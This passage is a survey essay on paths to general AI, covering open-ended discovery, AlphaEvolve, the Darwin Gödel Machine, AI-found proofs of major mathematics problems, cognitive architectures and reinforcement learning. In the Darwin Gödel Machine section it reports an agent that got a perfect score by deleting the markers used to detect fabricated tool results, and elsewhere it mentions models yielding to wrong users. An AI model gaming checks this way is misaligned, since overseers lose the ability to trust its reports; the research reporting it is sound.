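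Ineffable Intelligence has not yet produced public evidence that its approach works. FutureSearch's *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be*, a forecast that draws on interviews and job advertisements, found no paper, benchmark or demonstration as of November 2026. According to the forecast, Silver expects "extremely strong evidence" by about October 2027, and the company is building large simulated worlds with millions of interacting agents. Sutton's criticism of simulators would apply to these worlds too, unless the agents can use real experience to correct them. An agent that mastered such a world would be another success in simulation, like AlphaZero and AlphaStar. To show that experience can replace human data, the agent would also have to learn a useful task outside the simulation, with less practice than it would need if it started from scratch.

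## Open-ended discovery and self-chosen goals

An agent that mastered one of Ineffable Intelligence's simulated worlds would be pursuing goals its designers had chosen. Scientists also choose new goals as they work, because in answering one question they find others nobody had thought to ask. Some researchers think current methods lack this kind of endless invention, known as open-endedness.

### A definition based on surprise

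Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave the idea a formal definition. A system produces a series of artefacts, such as papers, designs or game strategies, and an observer tries to predict them. ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after studying the first t, and E is the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

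- Novelty: ∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Whatever the observer has studied so far, there is always a harder artefact to predict further ahead.
- Learnability: ∀T, ∀t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the earlier artefacts makes a later one easier to predict.

Suppose a student is reading a laboratory's papers in order, with these invented errors:

| Papers read so far | Error on paper 30 | Error on paper 40 |
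|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 bits | 80 bits |
| 20 | 30 bits | 60 bits |

The errors rise from left to right, which is novelty, and fall from top to bottom, which is learnability.

A television showing random static is not open-ended. The viewer soon learns that each dot is equally likely to be black or white, and after that every picture is as unpredictable as the last. If someone keeps switching to channels with new, unrelated patterns, the viewer keeps being surprised, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

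A finished chess engine fails the novelty condition because its way of playing never changes. An engine in training can meet the condition for a time. Hughes and colleagues count the successive versions of AlphaGo as open-ended for expert Go players, who found its moves surprising and played better after studying them. An observer who knew perfect play would find nothing new in any version, and an average player would eventually stop learning from them. Chess and Go also have a finite number of positions, so the novelty must run out.

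Science fits the definition best. A student who knows Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but studying the earlier work makes the later work easier to predict. Not every paper helps in practice, and Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker definition, under which further study only has to be unlikely to increase the student's prediction error.

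### Can a fixed dataset teach invention?

Hughes and colleagues use the definition to argue that larger pretraining will not produce superhuman intelligence:

1. A superhuman intelligence can do a wide range of tasks at a level no person can match.
2. People and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them must be capable of it too.
3. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model the same data, because that observer eventually has nothing left to learn.
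4. Therefore superhuman intelligence needs more than training on a fixed dataset.

The third premise is the weakest, because no human observer could absorb a whole training set. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model may therefore seem open-ended to people, but reply that its limits show in narrower areas such as planning. They also concede that a model's output depends on its prompt, so a model could in principle keep recombining ideas if something outside it checked the results. A further problem is that someone can know a system's rules without being able to predict their consequences, just as mathematicians who know the axioms still find new proofs.

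Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to collect a dataset that teaches invention efficiently in advance, because people seldom record how ideas develop. They do not claim that such a dataset is impossible. Their argument counts against relying on larger pretraining alone, but they think language models supply a sense of what people find interesting, which earlier open-ended systems lacked.

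### Evolution with a language model

Language models can improve evolutionary search, which makes altered copies of a program, tests them and repeats the process with the best ones. Random changes to code usually break it, but a language model can propose changes that a programmer might try, so many more of the copies work.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, repeats a simple loop:

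1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts open to change and writes a function that scores the results.
2. The software puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt.
3. Gemini models suggest edits.
4. The software runs and scores the new programs, stores them and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The standard method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels to 4-by-4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known answer in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. Genewein and colleagues add that it has improved circuits in production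 chips.

These are real discoveries, but people decided what would count as one. AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications from 49 to 48 after people had chosen that number as something worth reducing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to an agent's own code. Its name refers to a theoretical machine of Schmidhuber's that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test:

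1. An archive starts with one simple programming agent, a scaffold around a fixed language model.
2. The software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
3. The parent's code and a record of its failures go to a language model, which proposes an improvement, and the agent edits its own code to produce a child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still works.

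Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to compare several attempted solutions. When Zhang and colleagues always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive, progress was much slower, which suggests that some weak agents were useful steps towards strong ones.

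The language model's weights never changed, and people chose the benchmark and wrote the rule for picking parent agents. An agent could also score well without improving at the intended task. When the researchers rewarded agents for not making up the results of tools they had never run, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect made-up results.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

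Clune, Akarsh Kumar, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley suspect that the usual way of training networks also leaves them poorly organised for invention. Their 2025 paper *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* takes its evidence from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose which pictures to breed. A small network drew each picture by computing each point's colour from its position. Over many generations, visitors bred a picture of a skull that nobody had set out to make.

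Kumar and colleagues then trained another network of the same design to draw that skull by ordinary gradient descent. The two pictures looked almost identical, but the networks were very different internally. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained network, similar changes mostly distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in disconnected pieces, and entangled, because unrelated features depend on the same weights.

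If large models are organised this way, they might answer familiar questions well but struggle to vary an idea in meaningful ways. The skull example does not show that they are, because training on one picture does little to push a network to separate the mouth from the eyes, whereas a language model is trained on the same ideas in millions of contexts. The evidence from other trained networks is mixed. The taxi network's map of Manhattan looks fractured, but the attention operations that copy any token look like one reusable rule. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it would be evidence against a training method and not against neural networks, since a neural network also produced the evolved skull.

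### Einstein's falling man

According to IT之家's summary of his paper, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models cannot replace human genius because they lack the creative leap. His example is Einstein, who realised in 1907 that a man falling from a roof would not feel his own weight. Physicists already knew that all objects fall at the same rate, but in Newton's theory this was a coincidence. Einstein turned it into the principle that nobody in a small closed box could tell gravity from acceleration. Light crossing an accelerating box would seem to bend, so gravity must bend light. He completed general relativity in 1915.

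Applied to this case, the argument runs as follows:

1. Deduction can work out what follows from a theory's principles.
2. Einstein's principle did not follow from the existing theory, and the data did not force anyone to adopt it.
3. He reached it by imagining a physical situation.
4. Language models have no physical intuition to imagine with, so they cannot make such a leap.

Zahavy proposes letting AI systems run embodied simulations in virtual environments before they derive formulas or write code, so his argument does not rule out a language model connected to a good simulator. Its last step is also too hasty, because Einstein's approach was not the only one that worked. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg founded modern quantum mechanics while deliberately avoiding any picture of how electrons move inside an atom.

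Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, makes a broader objection. He told Transformer that a language model is like a net that has small holes however densely it is woven. He argues that a model with fixed weights can only recombine ideas it has stored, so it needs a symbolic procedure that can add new concepts. But recombining and inventing are hard to separate. Einstein wrote general relativity in the language of a geometry that Bernhard Riemann and others had developed decades earlier. The evidence from Cao's company is thin. The company reports that its system designed a strong, light sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, but Transformer's reporter got something similar from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

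### The mathematics of 2026

On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. The system found a smooth flow that reaches infinite speed in a finite time while a smooth outside force acts on it. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 agents working at once had a solution after 88 hours.

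In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Later that month OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies a strict limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate.

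Lean can confirm that every step of a proof follows, but people still have to check that the statement it proves is the intended one. By late November the position was as follows:

| Result | Outside checks | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | Lean accepts the code, and mathematicians believe the result | A written proof that matches the code |
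| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Depends on the paper | Human checks of results without Lean proofs |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean code addresses the problem | The written proof, which OpenAI had not published |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Lean specialists certified both the statement and the proof | A complete proof that people can read |
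| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | None reported | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough checks. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library ran several independent proof checkers on it. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files himself and found no errors or hidden assumptions (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He used Claude Code to run the checks, but the pass-or-fail result came from Lean's kernel and a separately written one.

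*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, found that a lemma in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper claims a stronger estimate than the accompanying Lean code proves, so the code cannot guarantee that the paper is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The Yang–Mills check was less independent, because OpenAI convened the committee. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee's members said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

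These proofs do poorly on learnability. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper, as it stood, "doesn't teach us much." Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a series of true but unreadable proofs would not be open-ended for human observers. That counts against the system's usefulness to mathematicians more than against its ability, since another AI system might be able to learn from the same series.

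### Solving, posing and inventing

Current systems can solve very hard problems that people have posed, but it is less clear how much help they needed. In a passage quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says it started its effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, alleges that OpenAI turned to the version of Navier–Stokes with an outside force only after learning of their work. If he is right, people chose the approach, though the agents still had to find the proof. Alpöge also chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

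Posing a good problem is a different ability from solving one, and none of these headline results demonstrates it. Riemann stated his hypothesis 167 years ago, and the Clay Institute published its list of problems in 2000. Some AI systems do set their own tasks. Hughes and colleagues describe Voyager, an agent in the video game Minecraft that uses a language model to propose its next goal and stores each working program for later use. They also describe AdA, a DeepMind agent that practised on games drawn from 25 billion variants, with software choosing the ones it could learn most from. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month, partly because people had fixed the range of possible games. Mathematics has no such limit, but Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of it might end up proving obscure theorems. A fair test would be to mix a model's research questions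 with those of mathematicians and see which ones specialists choose to work on without knowing the source.

It is still unclear whether a machine has invented an important concept. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Early signs point to a new connection. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The Yang–Mills proof looks even less like a conceptual leap. It extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. The work had lacked enough skilled labour, which AI systems can now supply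 in large amounts.

Rubinstein has begun writing a readable account of the Riemann proof, but his 265-page draft of 22 November relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Mathematicians will have to finish that work before they can tell whether Claude's steps contain a new idea. If they find one and use it in other problems, that will be much better evidence against Zahavy and Cao than the proof itself.

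## Cognitive architectures

Some researchers think fitting many abilities together is harder than adding any one of the missing abilities discussed so far, such as a world model or learning that lasts. They design cognitive architectures, which are arrangements of memories, processes and control meant to support all of an agent's thinking. The architecture stays the same from task to task, and only the knowledge in it changes.

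Allen Newell, a founder of AI at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in 1973 that psychologists were explaining one laboratory effect at a time and getting no closer to a theory of the whole mind. His 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* proposed building such a theory as a working program. The case for an architecture runs roughly as follows:

1. One mind handles every task a person does, using the same memories and the same ways of learning.
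2. A system that did likewise would have to keep track of its situation, recall what it knows, choose what to do next and learn from the result.
3. These jobs need separate parts with fixed roles.
4. Therefore general intelligence requires an architecture, and a single learned function from inputs to outputs is not enough.

The third premise could mean that engineers have to design the parts, or only that the parts have to exist, in which case training might produce them.

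### One decision in Soar

Newell's own candidate was Soar, which he created with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. The first version dates from 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Soar repeats a decision cycle with five phases, which *CogRec* (2025) lists as input, propose, select, apply and output. *NL2GenSym* (2025) illustrates the cycle with the water jug problem. In one version, an agent has a 3-litre jug, a 5-litre jug and a tap, and needs exactly 1 litre. The first cycle goes like this:

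1. **Input.** Working memory receives the current situation, which is that both jugs are empty.
2. **Propose.** Every rule whose conditions match the situation fires. One rule suggests filling the small jug and another suggests filling the large one.
3. **Select.** Soar compares any preferences that its rules have expressed and picks one suggestion.
4. **Apply.** Further rules update working memory to carry out the choice.
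5. **Output.** Soar sends the command to the robot arm or simulator, and the cycle starts again.

Here the agent has no rule for choosing between the jugs, so it cannot complete the third phase. This is an impasse, and Soar responds by creating a substate, a temporary workspace that records why the agent is stuck and links back to the original situation. The same decision cycle then runs inside the substate, where the agent can try each option on an imagined copy of the jugs. Filling the small jug first leads to a solution in four moves: fill it, pour it into the large jug, fill it again and top up the large jug, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug. Starting with the large jug takes at least six moves.

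The substate then disappears, and Soar stores the result as a new rule, a process called chunking. Here the rule is: if the goal is 1 litre and both jugs are empty, prefer to fill the 3-litre jug. The rule's conditions are the facts that existed before the impasse and contributed to the answer. If the colour of the jugs played no part, the rule omits it and works for any jugs of those sizes. The next time these conditions hold, the agent chooses at once. *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* describes chunking as "permanent goal-based caching" and reports Newell's hypothesis that all long-term learning happens this way.

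ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, also runs on rules but aims mainly to predict human behaviour, including how long people take. Soar's working memory has no size limit, as Laird notes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), while ACT-R works through a few small buffers. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, point to two other features. ACT-R chooses between rules by their learned usefulness, and the time it takes to recall a fact depends on the fact's activation. In the standard version, this is:

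activation = ln(Σ t^(−0.5)), summed over every past use of the fact, where t is the number of seconds since that use

Recall time is proportional to e^(−activation). If someone has used two facts once each, one 4 seconds ago and the other 100 seconds ago, e^(activation) is 0.5 for the newer fact and 0.1 for the older one, so the older fact takes five times as long to recall, other things being equal.

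### Four memories and a common model

Architects of such systems usually distinguish four kinds of memory.

| Memory | What it holds | Example for a cook | Form in Soar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | What matters now | The onions are in the pan | A graph of the current situation and goals |
| Episodic | Particular past events | Last Tuesday the sauce burned | Snapshots of earlier working memory |
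| Semantic | General facts | Sugar burns easily | A store of facts |
| Procedural | How to do things | How to whisk an egg | If–then rules |

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R, described what their architectures had in common, in a proposal now known as the Common Model of Cognition. A central working memory connects perception, movement, procedural memory and a declarative memory for facts and events. In people, one cycle takes about 50 milliseconds and selects a single action, so ten seconds of thought is a sequence of about 200 cycles. Learning goes on all the time as a by-product of these cycles.

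The agreement comes from people who had already built systems of this kind. Andrea Stocco and colleagues provided some independent support in 2021, when they found that the model fitted patterns of activity in brain scans better than several simpler arrangements did. But this is evidence about how human minds work, and an artificial system might reach the same abilities with a different arrangement.

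### What the classical systems achieved

A single cognitive architecture can support very different tasks. A Soar program flew simulated combat aircraft in a 1997 American military exercise, and another Soar agent, Rosie, learned dozens of games and puzzles from instructions in simple English. Many schools taught algebra with tutoring software based on ACT-R, another cognitive architecture.

But people had to supply most of the knowledge, and each new subject required more work from experts. The pilot program had more than 5,000 rules, and none of them would have helped with algebra. Chunking could not supply the missing knowledge, because it only saves conclusions that an agent can already reach. If nobody had told the jug agent that pouring stops when a jug is full, it would have predicted the wrong results and stored a bad rule. These systems also learned little from raw text, images or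 sound, so they had no equivalent of pretraining.

Newell's supporters can reply that the systems had a sound design but lacked knowledge, which language models now have. *CogRec* tests a product recommender that combines Soar with a language model. When Soar reaches an impasse, it queries the language model and stores the answer as a rule by chunking, so the next similar case needs no call to the model. But a wrong answer also becomes a permanent rule, so the program needs some way to check its rules against what users choose.

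### Architectures around language models

OpenCog Hyperon is the most ambitious current project in the older tradition. Ben Goertzel and colleagues described it in 2023 as a framework for AGI "at the Human Level and Beyond". It stores knowledge in one large graph, the Atomspace. The graph also holds programs written in a purpose-built language called MeTTa, so programs can inspect and rewrite one another. Logical inference, evolutionary program search and neural networks are all supposed to work on this graph. The plan relies on what Goertzel calls cognitive synergy, in which one process helps another that gets stuck, somewhat as a Soar substate resolves an impasse. For example, a neural network might suggest which of a million possible inferences to try first.

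The results published by 2025 were much more modest than the plan. The project had released early versions of the language and the graph software, along with small demonstrations, but no scores on broad tests comparable with those of leading language models. Synergy on the scale Goertzel describes is therefore still a hypothesis.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA), a 2023 paper by Theodore Sumers and colleagues, used the vocabulary of older cognitive architectures to describe language agents that already existed. In CoALA, working memory is the information the agent has available for its current decision. Episodic memory is a log of past events, and semantic memory is a searchable store of facts. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's code. The agent repeatedly proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out, much as Soar does.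 An action can be external, such as moving a robot, or internal, such as retrieving a memory or writing a new one.

The scheme makes gaps easy to spot. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, adds to its procedural memory by saving working programs, but it keeps no log of events to consult. CoALA does not show that an agent with all four kinds of memory would be generally intelligent, or even outperform one with a simple notebook.

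Fan and Lan compared ten classical architectures with eight general software frameworks for agents and 42 more specialised systems to see how much of the old designs had reached newer agents. The newer agents already had versions of many of the mechanisms, including adaptive memory and recovery from failure, though their developers had often arrived at them independently. Fan and Lan did not find certain combinations of mechanisms. For instance, none of the newer systems they reviewed combined all of Soar's steps for handling an impasse, which are to identify the type of failure, work on it in an isolated substate and compile the solution for future use. They did not claim that adding the missing combinations would improve performance, and nobody had independently repeated their classification.

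Edward Chang of Stanford thinks that organisation is the main thing missing. He first circulated his proposal in 2025, and it appeared at a major machine-learning conference as Chang (2026), *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*. He treats a language model as a necessary store of patterns and wants to add a layer with four jobs:

- bring the relevant patterns to bear on a task
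- check that the reasoning supports the answer
- keep a record of commitments and contradictions
- decide when to assert, revise or refuse an answer

For the first job, Chang scores each pattern with the formula S = ρ − d − γ log k. Here ρ is how strongly the prompt supports the pattern, d is how unstable the model's answers are when the prompt changes slightly, k is the number of examples, and γ sets the penalty for adding more. The model follows whichever pattern scores higher. To demonstrate this, Chang gave models two false equations, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, then asked for 8 − 3. Every leading model he tested answered 11, treating the minus sign as a plus.

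This shows that a few examples can override a strong habit, but it is ordinary in-context learning and needs no extra layer. The formula also implies that adding examples eventually harms results. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that hundreds or thousands of examples often improved results, which fits the formula only if γ is small.

Chang's better evidence concerns the second job. In his tests, models with more reasoning training gave in more often to users who were wrong, with the rate reaching 11.4% for GPT-5.1. This is a good reason to add checks, though much of the evidence comes from his own work and GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model. He also claims that reasoning training can only produce "fluent simulations of deliberation". If behaviour counted as real deliberation only when it came from a separate layer, that layer would be necessary by definition.

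His proposal counts against the view that pretraining and post-training are enough on their own. Current methods with a scaffold could still be enough, because the software he proposes, which makes several models debate, audits their reasoning and saves their conclusions, is a scaffold. LeCun's modular design, by contrast, would replace the language model at the centre.

### A workspace that nobody designed

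One classical architecture, LIDA, follows global workspace theory. The theory holds that many specialised processes in the human mind work in parallel, and that a small amount of information wins a competition to enter a shared workspace that all of them can read. LIDA's designers programmed the competition and the broadcast to all processes. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that training had produced something similar in Claude. They looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

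Their method starts with the vector at some middle layer of the network. They calculate how a small change to it would alter the final-layer vector at the same position and at later ones, then average over 1,000 passages:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(middle)

Multiplying a middle-layer vector by J, then converting the result into token scores as the last layer does, gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model output, immediately or later. The averaging separates a general tendency to output a word from effects specific to one passage. Each word also gets its own direction in the network, so the researchers could remove one concept and insert another.

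| Concept swapped | Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider for ant | Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | 8 | 6 |
| Spanish for French | Name a famous author in the passage's language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Spanish for French | Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, so the model was using it as an unspoken intermediate step. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last row shows that routine work does not depend on the workspace. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active concepts at each position across a wide band of layers, the model could still classify text and recall simple facts, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Its performance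 on mathematics dropped much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the written text then held what the workspace would otherwise have held.

The workspace is small, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six of them at once. It also existed before post-training, so next-token prediction was enough to produce it. This fits poorly with Chang's picture of a pretrained model as a mere store of patterns, since the network selects some of its contents for flexible use and handles others automatically.

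The method has limits, most of which Gurnee and colleagues point out. It detects only concepts that have a single-token name. It also produces an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear, but nothing shows that eight is the number of legs. Soar's working memory records such relations, but the experiments have not yet found the structured representations that Newell, Fodor and Pylyshyn thought essential. Nobody knows what determines which concepts enter the workspace.

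Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the finding. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call it a landmark. Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations have a privileged role but are not convinced that they form one unified system. These representations might instead be a collection of useful concepts that reach the rest of the network by separate routes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, so the effect is not limited to Claude.

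If Newell's third premise means that engineers must design every part, the workspace is good evidence against it, because training produced something that does part of the job of working memory. The weights also already hold general facts and skills. But Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude lacks episodic memory, because conversations do not change its weights, so either the scaffold has to keep a record of events or the weights have to change.

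## Whether post-training, tools and scaffolds fill the gaps

A scaffold can keep the record of events that a language model lacks, and developers try to fill other gaps with written reasoning, reinforcement learning and tools. The argument that current methods can reach general intelligence now depends on how much these additions achieve.

### What written steps make possible

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a prompt lists every swap of the cups. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. A transformer that answers immediately has to find the ball in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

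*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much written steps help. Without them, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Following the ball through a list of any length almost certainly falls outside that class, though this depends on a widely accepted but unproven conjecture.

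| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. It writes one token for each step of the machine. To read a cell of the tape, it uses attention to find the token that recorded the last change to that cell. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly finds that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit of size T can. Transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps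 is unlimited, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

These results answer LeCun's objection that language models do a fixed amount of computation, provided that the model can write before it answers. They are weaker evidence about what happens in practice. A transformer could merge the swaps in pairs, which would combine 1,000 swaps into a single rearrangement in ten rounds, so a large model may have enough layers to handle any list it is likely to see without writing. Writing can also be impractical, since a problem that needs n² steps would take a million tokens for an input of length 1,000.

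The proofs also use an idealised form of attention, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle, transformers could represent the solution, but ordinary training did not find it.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is supposed to teach models which steps to write. Critics think it mostly makes models more likely to give answers they could already give. If so, pretraining limits what post-training can achieve.

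Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100. In this invented example, it makes a model much better at one problem and worse at another:

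| | Success per attempt on problem A | Success per attempt on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared openly available models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt at mathematics, programming and questions about images. But as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them. On one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

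Lucky guesses do not explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. Programs are also very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The researchers concluded that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They limited this conclusion to current training methods, and suggested that longer training or interaction with an environment might do more.

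A common training method, GRPO, helps explain the pattern. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training makes the successful reasoning more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problems that would most extend its abilities.

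### Evidence of new abilities

Researchers at Nvidia challenged the critics in 2025 with ProRL, a method that trains a model for much longer and tries to keep its attempts varied. They reported new abilities on tasks that the original model did badly. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom helped create ProRL, then compared the original and ProRL-trained models in *The Invisible Leash*, using thousands of attempts per question on many of the tests. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original could solve.

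Some of ProRL's most impressive gains were in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original model, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts Wu and colleagues tested.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of a new ability. It adapted a video game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming notation for it. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning.

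Ordinary training had failed because every attempt earned zero reward. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps before suddenly rising to nearly 100%. The model had failed all 12,800 attempts beforehand, so its original success rate was probably below 0.03%. Those failures don't prove that the ability was wholly absent, but "sharpening" is a poor description of a change that large. The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a complete solution.

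The results may conflict because the studies used tasks that pretraining covers to different degrees. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning adds abilities when pretraining has covered a task only thinly and the training problems are just beyond what the model can do. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers well, while Sun and colleagues used an unfamiliar notation. Forgetting can also hide real gains, according to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). A model may learn from hard problems while losing solutions to others, so the total number it solves hardly changes.

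Help from a stronger model can also let a model solve more problems. Cai and colleagues identified problems near the limit of what each model could solve, trained the model on a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then used reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under reinforcement learning alone. But some of the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the gain does not show that a model could have found that reasoning alone.

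It is less clear whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as gravity and a moving box, but almost none that needed a new kind of solution. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem required both. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in programming because a model can join two pieces of code without inventing a new method. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend two-part solutions to longer ones, but only if earlier training had included some two-part examples.

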